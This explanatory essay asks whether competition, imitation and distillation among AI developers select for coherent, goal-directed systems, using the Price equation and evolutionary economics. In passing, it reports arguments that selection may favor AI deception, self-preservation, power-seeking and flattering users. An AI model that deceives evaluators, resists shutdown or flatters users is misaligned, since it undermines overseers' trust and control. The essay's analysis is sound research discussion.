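# Imitation, Distillation and Shared Base Models as Limits on Selection Among AI Systems

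## The argument that competition makes AI systems coherent

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training on data gradually adjusts. Developers, the organizations that train or adapt these models, compete for customers, investment and computing power. Some writers on AI safety think this competition will replace systems that have muddled or self-defeating preferences with systems that pursue consistent goals. This worries them because a capable system that steadily pursues a goal will often achieve it, and people may not share that goal.

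Competition can only select among systems that differ, though, and AI developers copy one another. They reuse each other's architectures. An architecture specifies the parts of a model's network and how they connect, and a developer usually settles it before training starts. Many developers begin from a base model (also called a foundation model), which someone has trained on broad data and others adapt to their own uses. They adapt it mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, such as a bank's customer-service transcripts. A base model and all the models derived from it form a lineage. Developers also use distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation can pass on the teacher's behavior even when the teacher's weights stay secret.

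### Coherence and the money pump

An agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent enough that it never accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The usual example of incoherence is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it holds for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then holds A again but is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

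An intelligent agent can have circular preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same, so they prefer one lump to two and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they like sweet coffee, so they prefer three to one.

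The simple money pump works only on an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that knows the whole sequence in advance can reason backwards. It knows it would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 3 dollars less than it started with. It prefers C to A, so it pays one dollar for C and refuses the remaining swaps.

Gustafsson shows that a cleverer trader can get around this. Suppose the agent holds A and the trader announces a schedule of offers. The agent can pay a dollar now to keep A and end the trading. If it declines, the trader will offer B for A, and if it declines that too, C for A. The agent foresees that it would take C at the last stage, so at the middle stage it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A minus a dollar, and the agent prefers A to B by enough to pay. It pays,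 although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. If the preferences stay the same as the sums grow, a longer schedule of the same kind costs the agent more than a million dollars.

Philosophers use such cases to defend expected utility theory, which says that a rational agent attaches a number (a utility) to each outcome, weights the numbers by probability and picks the option with the highest average. Gustafsson finds convincing money pumps against violations of three of the theory's four basic axioms, and something close to one for the fourth. How much an incoherent system loses in practice, however, depends on how often a market happens to present the right offers in the right order, which the theorems don't cover.

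### From coherence to goals

People fear goal-directed systems, not coherence alone. A goal-directed system reliably acts to bring about particular outcomes across varied situations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, separated the two ideas with the example of a robot twitching on the floor. One can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The robot maximizes that function perfectly, yet nobody would call it goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the reasoning in two premises. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but holds that it misses a real connection between coherence and goals.

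Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a looser connection. She replied that Shah's point concerns logical implication, whereas what matters is whether pressure towards coherence makes some behaviors more likely than others. She also denied that an agent is internally coherent just because an observer can rationalize its behavior. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but the second couple will probably drive off once their quarrel ends.

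Grace argues that a system that resolves its inner conflicts becomes more goal-directed because it wastes less effort. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities, for example, spends much of its effort undoing its own work. The system is also more likely to stay close to its old behavior than to become consistent in some odd way. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than develop a preference for one exact sequence of trades. It stays much the same but loses less along the way, so it pushes harder in whatever direction it was already going.

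Grace names three routes by which this pressure could reach an AI system. The system might reform itself, its makers or their selection procedures might favor coherence, or coherent systems might beat incoherent ones in competition. She works out only self-reform and says she expects the others to be similar but hasn't thought them through, so the competitive route is the least developed part of her case. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written primarily by Grace, lists what must hold before an agent changes without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, stand to lose enough from it to bother, take the loss as a reason to reform, and be able to alter its own preferences.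 The page concludes that, for all anyone knows, the force may often be too weak to matter. A system with no preferences to thwart is under no such pressure.

Shah's construction raises a different problem when competition is supposed to make systems coherent. Gustafsson meets a similar difficulty in decision theory. If an agent may count "A when I could have kept A for free" as a separate outcome from plain A, it can excuse any sequence of choices. He therefore allows only distinctions that a rational agent may care about. A market applies a much cruder test, which does not depend on whether the agent is coherent by its own standards. The twitching robot would find no buyers, however coherent it was, while a system with circular preferences about things that never come up in its work may do very well. Competition can plausibly reward consistency in handling the resources that keep a system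 in use, but not coherence in general. Grace herself suggests that competitive pressure would affect how systems value such resources.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the competitive route needs five premises:

1. Incoherent systems lose resources, such as money, customers or computing power, that coherent systems keep.
2. Systems that keep their resources displace systems that lose them.
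3. Systems differ in how coherent they are.
4. Coherence carries over when developers copy a system or build its successor.
5. The competition runs for enough rounds that small advantages add up.

If all five hold, AI systems will become more coherent on average. If Grace is also right about waste, they will become more goal-directed too. No individual system has to improve for this to happen. The argument relies on selection, in which a population changes because variants with some traits survive or spread more than others. Selection requires variation, meaning differences in a trait among the members of the population.

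The premises depend on each other. If half of all systems are coherent at the start, and in each round the coherent ones leave 10 percent more copies than the others, about 72 percent of systems are coherent after ten rounds and more than 99 percent after fifty. But if every system starts out with the same incoherence, competition changes nothing, however long it continues, unless new variation enters from outside.

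The argument also depends on what counts as a member of the population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection, because developers copy, modify, distill into successors or abandon these. Adjusting weights within one training run is part of a single model's development. Training might well make a model more coherent, but that coherence would come through the model's makers, as Grace describes, and would not require any rival model to fail.

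The premise that traits carry over to later systems is easy to grant for AI, perhaps too easy. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection works on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. A developer who finds a circular preference and trains it away can pass the fix on to every later model, so coherence could rise even if competition displaced few systems. But if the developer never notices the circular preference, later models inherit it in the same way.

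### Hendrycks's Darwinian case

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the fullest Darwinian argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary in their traits, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones (which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants spread at different rates (differential fitness). Neither these conditions nor the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes, refers to DNA, so Hendrycks applies the same logic to ideas, products and web browsers.

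In this argument, retention is a broad condition. It holds if developers copy a model, modify an older version, or train a new model to imitate an old one. It holds even when they train from scratch, because they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Differential fitness holds because users adopt some systems more than others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

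Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect variation among AI systems. He thinks it unlikely that one AI will pull ahead overnight before others have spread, so there will probably be many. Users' needs also differ, since individuals will fine-tune a generic assistant, armies will want systems for defense, and companies will want systems that make money. A mixed population also copes better with change, which is why some farmers plant several strains of a crop, and a group of varied models tends to give more accurate answers than a single model. Hendrycks and his co-authors repeated this expectation in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), writing that many developers will make many systems with varying features and that competition will decide which features become common.

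These reasons are weaker than they look. The resilience and accuracy that variety brings benefit a population or a group of models working together, but they give no single developer a motive to build something unusual. Hendrycks warns elsewhere in the same paper against supposing that evolution works for the good of the species, and the warning applies here. The point about different needs is better because it rests on what individual buyers want. Yet fine-tuning a generic assistant for a law firm and for a hospital produces two systems that differ in what they know and how they talk. They may not differ in coherence, which is the trait that must vary for the selection argument to work.

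Hendrycks does not argue for coherence either. He concludes that selection will favor selfish AI systems, where "selfish" describes behavior that increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. His main examples are deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Getting from selfishness to coherence requires a further assumption, such as that systems which waste fewer resources spread faster, or that a system working against itself cannot preserve itself for long. Both are plausible, but Hendrycks's list of traits that help a system spread includes one that does not require coherence. A system may win users by only appearing useful or by telling them what they want to hear, and one that agrees with each user in turn may contradict itself repeatedly and still gain users.

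The most developed reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum that processes can satisfy to very different degrees. The results of selection depend on who does the selecting. Dog breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, and dogs that attack people often leave no offspring. Boudry and Friederich see AI as closer to a domesticated species than a wild one as long as humans decide which systems to build, release and continue, and they see no general reason to expect selfishness from it. But they agree that systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be dangerous.

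Researchers still disagree about how close that danger is. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry responded that the paper overstates how close AI has come to a dangerous Darwinian regime. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious harm.

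This dispute matters less for coherence than for selfishness, because breeders may want coherence too. Grace gives the example of an owner who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Owner and AI could have done better together, so the owner has a reason to fix or replace the AI. Human control weakens the argument that competition makes AI systems selfish, but one can still argue that it makes them coherent, provided that owners can see the incoherence and care about what they lose by it.

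### Where copying enters

Boudry and Friederich make another point that bears on coherence. In the textbook case of natural selection, offspring inherit only from their parents, and lines of descent branch like a tree. When innovations pass freely between lineages, they argue, selection "loses traction." Hendrycks describes such borrowing in a hypothetical story about how AI might develop: "Corporations with less capable designs will copy more capable designs." He presents this as selection, since the better design spreads, but the population also loses a variant whenever a developer drops its own design for a rival's. His history of web browsers ends with Microsoft doing this when it retired Internet Explorer and moved to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

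Copying therefore supports one of the five premises, because it passes coherence from one system to the next, but weakens another, because it makes systems differ less in coherence. Natural selection also reduces variation, but in biology mutation keeps supplying more. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that today's AI lacks such a supply, because heritable variation does not arise naturally in large single models, and that selection alone makes a population more alike. It proposes deliberately mutating models as a remedy. *Task Ecologies*, however, counts changes to architecture and to the mix of training data as mutations, and developers make such changes all the time. The definitions do not establish how much variation these changes add, or whether any of it is variation in coherence.

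Copying also threatens the premise that incoherent systems lose resources, though less directly. A developer who imitates a rival can see that the rival's model sells, but it is much harder to see why. The model may sell because of its price, speed or pleasant manner, while its inconsistent preferences do nothing to help. Grace even allows that incoherence might sometimes be an advantage, as hypocrisy can be among social animals. In either case the imitator copies the inconsistency too. Once most of the market has done the same, the inconsistency no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage, because customers can leave an incoherent system only if somebody is selling a more coherent one.

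## How much variation selection needs

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, applies to AI systems as well as to organisms, so one can use it to work out how much selection slows when developers copy each other.

### The Price equation

The equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The trait, z, is a system's score on some test of coherence. A bar over a letter means the average across the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average score over one round. Fitness, w, is the number of copies or successors a system leaves. Δz without the bar is the difference between a system's score and the average score of its successors, and E means the average over all systems. Dividing by the average fitness, w̄, removes the effect of overall population growth.

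Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is calculated by multiplying each system's difference from the average fitness by its difference from the average score, then averaging the results across systems. The covariance is positive when the more coherent systems leave more successors. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the covariance part of the equation "selection" and the rest "transmission". Transmission changes the average score because successors differ from the systems they came from.

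The covariance also equals a slope times a variance. The slope is the extra fitness that goes with one more point on the trait score, and the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

Suppose five systems score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on coherence. Each extra point adds 0.1 to a system's fitness, the average number of successors it leaves, so fitness ranges from 0.8 for the least coherent system to 1.2 for the most coherent. Successors score the same as the systems they came from, so the transmission term is zero. The mean score is 3, the variance is 2 and the average fitness is 1. The mean score therefore rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in one round, to 3.2.

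Now suppose developers have borrowed so much from each other that the scores run only from 2.8 to 3.2, in steps of 0.1. A point of coherence gives the same advantage as before, but the variance is now 0.02, so the mean rises by only 0.002. The range of scores has shrunk to a tenth, but selection is a hundred times slower because variance depends on the squares of the scores' distances from the mean.

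As Gardner stresses, the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Predicting the next round would also take a model of why some systems spread. The equation does show that selection for coherence requires variation in coherence as well as a benefit from it, since even a very large slope multiplied by zero variance gives zero.

Transmission can also hide how selection is acting. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers from the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with complex songs, so selection favored complexity, but songs still became simpler because learners forgot some of the surprising turns. The trend looked almost the same both when learners picked teachers at random and forgot details, and when they preferred simple songs and remembered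 them well.

A steady rise in the coherence of AI systems would be just as ambiguous. If developers made every successor 0.2 points more coherent than its predecessor, average coherence would rise as fast as it does in the first round of the five-system example, even if no system outgrew another. If every successor in that example were instead 0.3 points less coherent, the average would fall by 0.1 in the first round, even though the more coherent systems were outgrowing the others.

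### Copying as reproduction

In Nettle's simulations, a singer's fitness is the number of learners who take something from that singer. By this definition, a developer who copies a rival's system gives that system another successor, while the developer's own abandoned system gets none.

In the example of five systems with scores from 1 to 5, imitation can reverse the effect of selection if the system that scores 2 becomes the market leader and the other four developers drop their own designs to copy it. The leader then has five successors, including its own continuation, and the other systems, three of which scored higher, have none. The covariance is −1, so the mean falls from 3 to 2 in one round. Under the ordinary growth rates, selection would have needed six rounds to raise the mean by one point. All five systems now score 2, so the variance is zero and an advantage for coherence can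 no longer change anything.

Whether this change counts as selection or drift depends on why the leader was ahead. If it won because it was cheap, the market selected for low prices and coherence fell as a side effect. If it won by luck, the change is drift, which comes from chance in who gets copied. Gardner separates the two by replacing the number of successors each system actually had with its expected number, averaged over all the ways events could have gone. If each of the five systems was equally likely to become the leader, they all have the same expected fitness and the selection term is zero. In both cases the copying is fast and leaves no variation for later selection to act on.

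The split between selection and transmission also depends on the units counted. If the units are developers instead of designs, each developer has exactly one successor, itself in the next round, so all have the same fitness. The whole fall of one point then moves into the transmission term. People who disagree about whether imitation is a form of selection may therefore be describing the same events with different units.

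Developers rarely copy everything. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases where one thing descends from another only to some degree. Suppose the four followers each move halfway towards the leader's score of 2. The scores become 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. Selection for coherence can continue, but at a quarter of its former speed.

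New designs can also replace some of the variation that copying removes. If copying cuts the variance to a quarter in every round and new designs then add 0.3, the variance settles at about 0.4. Selection then raises the mean by about 0.04 a round, a fifth of the original rate. So selection for coherence can continue despite copying, as long as developers keep introducing systems that differ in coherence and not just in price or tone of voice.

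### Luck in small populations

So far each system has left exactly the number of successors one would expect. In a small population luck can easily outweigh a modest advantage. Population geneticists measure this with the fixation probability, the chance that a new variant which starts as a single copy eventually replaces all others. For a haploid population, in which each individual carries one copy of each gene, Okada and Hallatschek (2021), in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, give the standard formula:

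(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here N is the population size, s is the variant's advantage (0.03 if it leaves 3 percent more successors than its rivals), and e is about 2.718. The formula approximates a model in which each new member's parent is drawn at random from the previous generation, with slightly better odds for the better variant. As s approaches 0, the result approaches 1/N. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) explains this by symmetry, since N equally fit individuals each have the same chance of being the one whose descendants take over.

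| Population size | Variant is 3% better | No difference | Variant is 3% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 20 | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 6% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

In a population of five, a 3 percent advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over from 20 percent to only 22 percent, and a variant that is 3 percent worse still takes over 18 percent of the time. In a population of 1,000, the better variant's chance is only about 6 percent, but that is nearly 60 times its chance by luck alone, and the worse variant has practically no chance.

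Most good variants disappear even in large populations because they start out rare. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, calculate that a single copy with a small advantage has about a 37 percent chance of leaving no successors in the first round. They find that when every individual has a similar chance to reproduce, luck matters more than selection for advantages below about 1/(2N), where N is the population size. That threshold is 10 percent for a population of five and 0.05 percent for a population of 1,000. If only five AI systems compete, a difference in coherence that changes growth by less than about 10 percent will spread or vanish mostly by luck.

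The formula assumes a population of constant size, but the size of the AI market changes. Joshi and colleagues show that a variant has a better chance if it enlarges the whole population, especially while it is still rare. A coherent system that made customers trust AI products in general might benefit this way, though its rivals would also gain from that trust.

### Developers, models or products

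The answer depends heavily on what N counts. There are far fewer developers of leading models than products built on their models, and the number of base models is in between. For the argument about coherence, N should count the units that can differ in coherence, pass that difference on, and succeed or fail separately.

Customers choose among products, but if a thousand products run on five base models and fine-tuning doesn't change their coherence, customers are choosing among at most five levels of coherence. Fine-tuning may well change coherence in some products, but the change lasts only if somebody carries it into a later system. When a product switches to its base model's successor, it loses whatever its own fine-tuning had added unless the company repeats that work.

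Population geneticists have a similar problem with animals, since a large herd may descend mostly from a few males. They use an effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would show the same amount of drift, and is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals. Joshi and colleagues give a version of the fixation formula that includes both numbers. With 1,000 individuals but an effective size of five, a variant with a 3 percent advantage takes over about 0.12 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by luck alone. Selection among a thousand products with that effective size is therefore as weak as in a population of five.

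Uneven copying also makes a slightly better variant less likely to take over. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* examines a rule of thumb that, in a large population, the variant's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage divided by the variance in the number of successors. With a 3 percent advantage and a variance of 1, the chance is about 6 percent. If a few models get most of the copies and the variance rises to 20, the chance falls to 0.3 percent.

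Okada and Hallatschek studied even more lopsided populations, in which one individual occasionally produces a large share of the next generation. Whether a variant takes over then depends mainly on whether such an individual happens to carry it, and less on the variant's own advantage. They also found that a rare variant typically declines in these populations even if it has no disadvantage, because the individual with so many offspring usually carries a common variant. Very occasionally it carries the rare one, which then gains enormously. A developer's unusually coherent design would be in the rare variant's position if most of the industry copied whichever model was currently famous.

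Developers are the right unit if coherence depends on how a company works, for example on which tests it runs before a release. Evidence from other industries suggests that selection among companies is rather weak. In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found that manufacturing productivity in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States rose mostly because companies learned, and less because productive companies took market share from others. They also found only a weak relationship between a company's productivity and its growth in all four countries. The coherence of a company's AI model probably matters less to its growth than productivity does, since productivity directly affects costs. However, AI companies may compete more fiercely than manufacturers do, so the comparison is only suggestive.

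The right unit to count depends on where the incoherence comes from. If it comes from data that all developers use, there are fewer independent variants than base models. If it comes from a product's own instructions, the number of products may be about right.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks corporations do not evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the Price equation against a claim much like the competitive argument. Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, because limited resources and competing actors that pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied that one has to ask how much pressure they create.

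Corporations compete, sometimes produce spin-offs and sometimes fail. But a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because a company's character depends heavily on its senior people, and a chief executive cannot be copied. If companies no longer resemble their ancestors four generations back, selection can accumulate over four generations at most. Bankruptcy does remove incompetent companies, so the ones we see are more competent than a random sample would be. Yudkowsky compares this to stars, where we are less likely to see the ones that burn out quickly, but the survivors do not pass on their longevity to new stars.

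He concludes that people design the complicated features of companies and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work. If one of five equally promising AI systems survives a round of selection, the outcome gives about 2.3 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the five systems are identical, the outcome gives no information about which design is better.

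Yudkowsky lists seven conditions for selection to build complex adaptations:

1. Entities make copies of themselves.
2. Their characteristics differ substantially.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction.
5. Descendants inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New individuals often replace a significant part of the breeding population.
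7. All this continues through many rounds.

This test is much stricter than Lewontin's three conditions, which Hendrycks uses. AI models pass parts of it more easily than corporations do, because developers can copy a model's weights exactly and new models replace old ones quickly. But exact copying also reduces the variation that selection needs. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying nanodevices so that any error would scramble them completely. The devices could then copy themselves vast numbers of times and hardly evolve, because all the copies would be the same.

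He points out that correlation can mislead when variance is compressed. Suppose one quantity ranges from 0 to 9 and another only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. The two can be perfectly correlated, but their covariance is tiny, and selection depends on covariance. The same applies to the five systems after copying squeezed their scores together. The most coherent system still grew fastest, and the correlation between coherence and growth was as strong as before, so a study that reported only that correlation would not show that selection had become a hundred times slower.

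The requirement for many rounds is also hard to meet. In a companion essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky estimates that a successful variant needs 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population, where N is the population size and s is the variant's advantage. For 1,000 systems and a 3 percent advantage, that is about 460 generations, or 230 years at two model generations a year. With a 30 percent advantage, it would take 23 years. Competition can make AI systems coherent within a decade only if coherence brings a large advantage or developers deliberately copy the coherent systems.

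Some readers of the essay objected that companies were the wrong unit of selection. One pointed out that companies can copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another, Rafe Furst, cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats generalized business plans as the unit. Furst thought such plans met all of Yudkowsky's conditions. A third reader doubted that people copy business plans accurately enough. That doubt applies much less to AI models with downloadable weights. But if designs are the unit, copying becomes the main form of reproduction, and the population can lose its variation as quickly as the five systems did.

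### When one round is enough

Yudkowsky's conditions concern complex adaptations, which selection has to build in many steps. Another commenter on the essay objected that selection can have dramatic results without building anything. For example, nanodevices might copy themselves until a separate mechanism switches them off. If one device has a broken switch, its descendants will keep copying, and a single round of selection could be disastrous.

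The objection is right, and the competitive argument for coherence also doesn't strictly need selection to produce coherent systems, because developers could build them and the market would only have to select them. Suppose the system that scores 5 leaves ten successors while each of the other four leaves one. After one round, its successors make up 71 percent of the population, and the mean score rises from 3 to about 4.3.

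But this requires the decisive variant to exist already and to survive until its advantage counts. When the four developers copied the system that scored 2, the most coherent system disappeared before anyone could learn how much coherence helped. The variant also needs a large advantage. In a large population, a variant that leaves twice as many successors as its rivals takes over about 80 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for one that leaves 3 percent more. A nanodevice that only copies itself gains a huge advantage from a broken off-switch. The benefit of coherence to an AI system depends on what customers ask of it and whether they notice inconsistencies. It might be large for a system that manages money for years without supervision, but it is probably small for one that answers unrelated questions.

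### Variation used up and variation never present

Successful selection uses up variation, so low variation does not always mean that selection has failed. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) recounts that the geneticist Ronald Fisher compared his theorem about selection to the second law of thermodynamics because selection needs a "reservoir" of variance. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a version of Fisher's theorem from the Price equation by using fitness as the trait. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each round by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, until only the fittest of the original types remain.

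If nobody copies a rival and growth rates stay the same, the mean score of the five systems rises from 3 to 4.4 after ten rounds, and the next round adds only 0.07. After fifty rounds the mean is 4.99, and hardly any variation remains because coherent systems have displaced the others.

An observer who finds five systems with identical coherence scores cannot tell from the scores alone why they match. They may all score 5 because competition removed the rest. They may all score 2 because everyone copied a cheap leader, which removed the variation in coherence without selecting for it. Or they may all score 3 because they began from the same base model and never differed. The Price equation gives zero further selection in all three cases, but the similarity supports the claim that competition makes systems coherent only in the first.

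Harris also considers AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness need not increase in this model, since a system may design a worse successor, which may design an even worse one. Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest level within reach if it has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Greater fitness implies greater coherence only if humans give more computing power to more coherent systems. If they also give more to systems that deceive human evaluators, the model selects for deception too. The model also leaves out the copying that could remove a good design early on, because its systems do not communicate or change their designs in response to their rivals.

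Some incoherence may remain even after selection for coherence stops having an effect. As systems improve, the remaining differences between them may matter less and less to their success. In a population of five, once a difference changes success by less than about 10 percent, luck mostly decides which version survives. In a larger population, selection would also remove smaller faults.

Finding out whether selection has used up variation requires the history of the population as well as its present state. If competition removed the variation, there should be records of less coherent systems losing customers because of their incoherence, and average coherence should have risen as those systems disappeared. If copying removed it, the records would show developers replacing their designs soon after a rival succeeded, whether or not the rival was more coherent. If the systems had a common origin,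 they would have been similar from their first releases.

A developer could also run an experiment by offering customers a noticeably more coherent system at the same price and quality as the others. If the system gained users quickly, the market could still select for coherence and had only lacked a more coherent option. If it gained none, either existing systems were already coherent enough for customers, or customers could not see the difference.

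## Why organizations copy each other

The reasons companies copy each other affect how much useful variation is lost. A developer that tests a rival's method before adopting it will probably keep whatever it already has that works better, but one that copies because nobody knows what works may replace a good design with a worse one. Economists and sociologists studied copying under uncertainty long before the AI industry existed, and they disagree about whether it improves organizations or only makes them more alike.

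### Imitation as heredity

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian wanted to explain how markets could reward efficient firms even if no manager knew how to maximize profits. Under uncertainty, each action a firm might take has a range of possible results, which overlaps with the ranges for other actions. One product may have higher average profits than another but a greater risk of heavy losses. A manager can prefer one but can't know which will earn more. Alchian therefore looked at what happens afterwards, when firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

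In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though people might call them wise. If the gas moves to another road, travelers stuck there can set off again, so the traffic shifts even though nobody has changed course. The traffic can shift this way only because the travelers started out on different roads.

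Alchian stresses that firms need positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Similarly, an incoherent AI system can survive if its rivals are no more coherent.

Long success does not prove skill either. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The players in the lead would be there by luck, so studying them would not show anyone how to win. A few years at the top of the AI market are also poor evidence of a superior design, but competitors may have little other evidence.

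Managers look for what successful firms have in common and copy it. Alchian thinks this is how industries acquire conventional markups and "orthodox" accounting ratios. Managers imitate because they have no clear criterion for making decisions, conditions keep changing, and they know that their position relative to competitors is crucial. Imitation also protects them from blame, since a failure is easier to excuse if they were following convention than if they were experimenting.

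Alchian doubts that firms could find the best course by trial and error instead. He compares such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. If conditions change, the firm also can't tell whether its latest move was an improvement. AI developers have an advantage because they can train small models with two different designs on the same data and compare them. But they can't rerun last year's market to see whether a more coherent model would have sold better.

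In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Some innovations are deliberate, but others happen when a firm makes a mistake while imitating a rival and succeeds partly because of it. Other firms then copy the mistake. Imitation can therefore produce variation as well as destroy it, and it produces more when copying is harder. A developer who reconstructs a rival's method from a few published hints will probably get some of it wrong, but one who downloads the rival's weights gets an exact copy.

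Alchian's most important point for the argument about coherence is that the market selects only among actions that somebody has tried. How common a type of firm becomes depends on both how likely it is to appear and how likely it is to survive once it exists. He saw no reason to assume that the actions most likely to succeed are also the ones firms are most likely to try. Even if competition strongly rewards coherence, it can't select a coherent system that nobody has built. Suppose each developer, working alone, has a 1 percent chance of building an unusually coherent system. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one such system reaches the market is about 5 percent. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 1 percent.

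### Imitation for legitimacy

The best-known sociological account of why organizations copy each other began with what Walter Powell saw from an office window at Yale's management school in 1979 (Harrison, 2024, *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*). Students came to campus in jeans and bright colors, but before job interviews with consulting firms they changed in the bathrooms into white shirts and navy jackets. Powell and a colleague, Paul DiMaggio, had also studied publishers and cultural organizations that had once been diverse but had become more standardized.

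In 1983 they published a general explanation, which later appeared in a collection as DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited*. They call the process by which organizations grow alike isomorphism. Competitive isomorphism occurs when competition eliminates unsuitable forms, so that the survivors resemble each other. DiMaggio and Powell don't deny that this happens, but they think it leaves out much of modern life. Organizations also need legitimacy, which means that governments, funders, professionals and the public accept them as proper. The need for legitimacy leads to institutional isomorphism, which has three forms:

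- Coercive isomorphism results from pressure by governments, by other organizations that control money or supplies, or by public expectations.
- Mimetic isomorphism results from uncertainty, when organizations copy others that seem successful or legitimate.
- Normative isomorphism results from professional life, because people with the same training and contacts bring the same ideas to each employer.

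All three can operate at once, as they did at WNET, a New York public television station that DiMaggio and Powell observed. WNET depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had a reason not to upset critics in Washington. In its industry, staff moved between employers and organizations copied competitors in uncertain times. WNET also hired consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. DiMaggio and Powell wrote that such consultants spread "a few organizational models throughout the land."

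They expect organizations to copy each other most when it is unclear which methods lead to which results, and when goals are ambiguous. They also expect a field to become uniform faster if there are few visible organizational models to copy. Organizations can become more alike even if the practices they copy don't make them more efficient, because an organization that resembles its peers may find it easier to recruit staff, win contracts and qualify for grants.

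Alchian, like DiMaggio and Powell, argues that uncertainty leads to copying. In his account, a copied practice still has to pay for itself, and a firm that copies too many bad ones will fail. But in DiMaggio and Powell's account, being similar to other organizations may bring in resources directly, which can keep a bad practice going.

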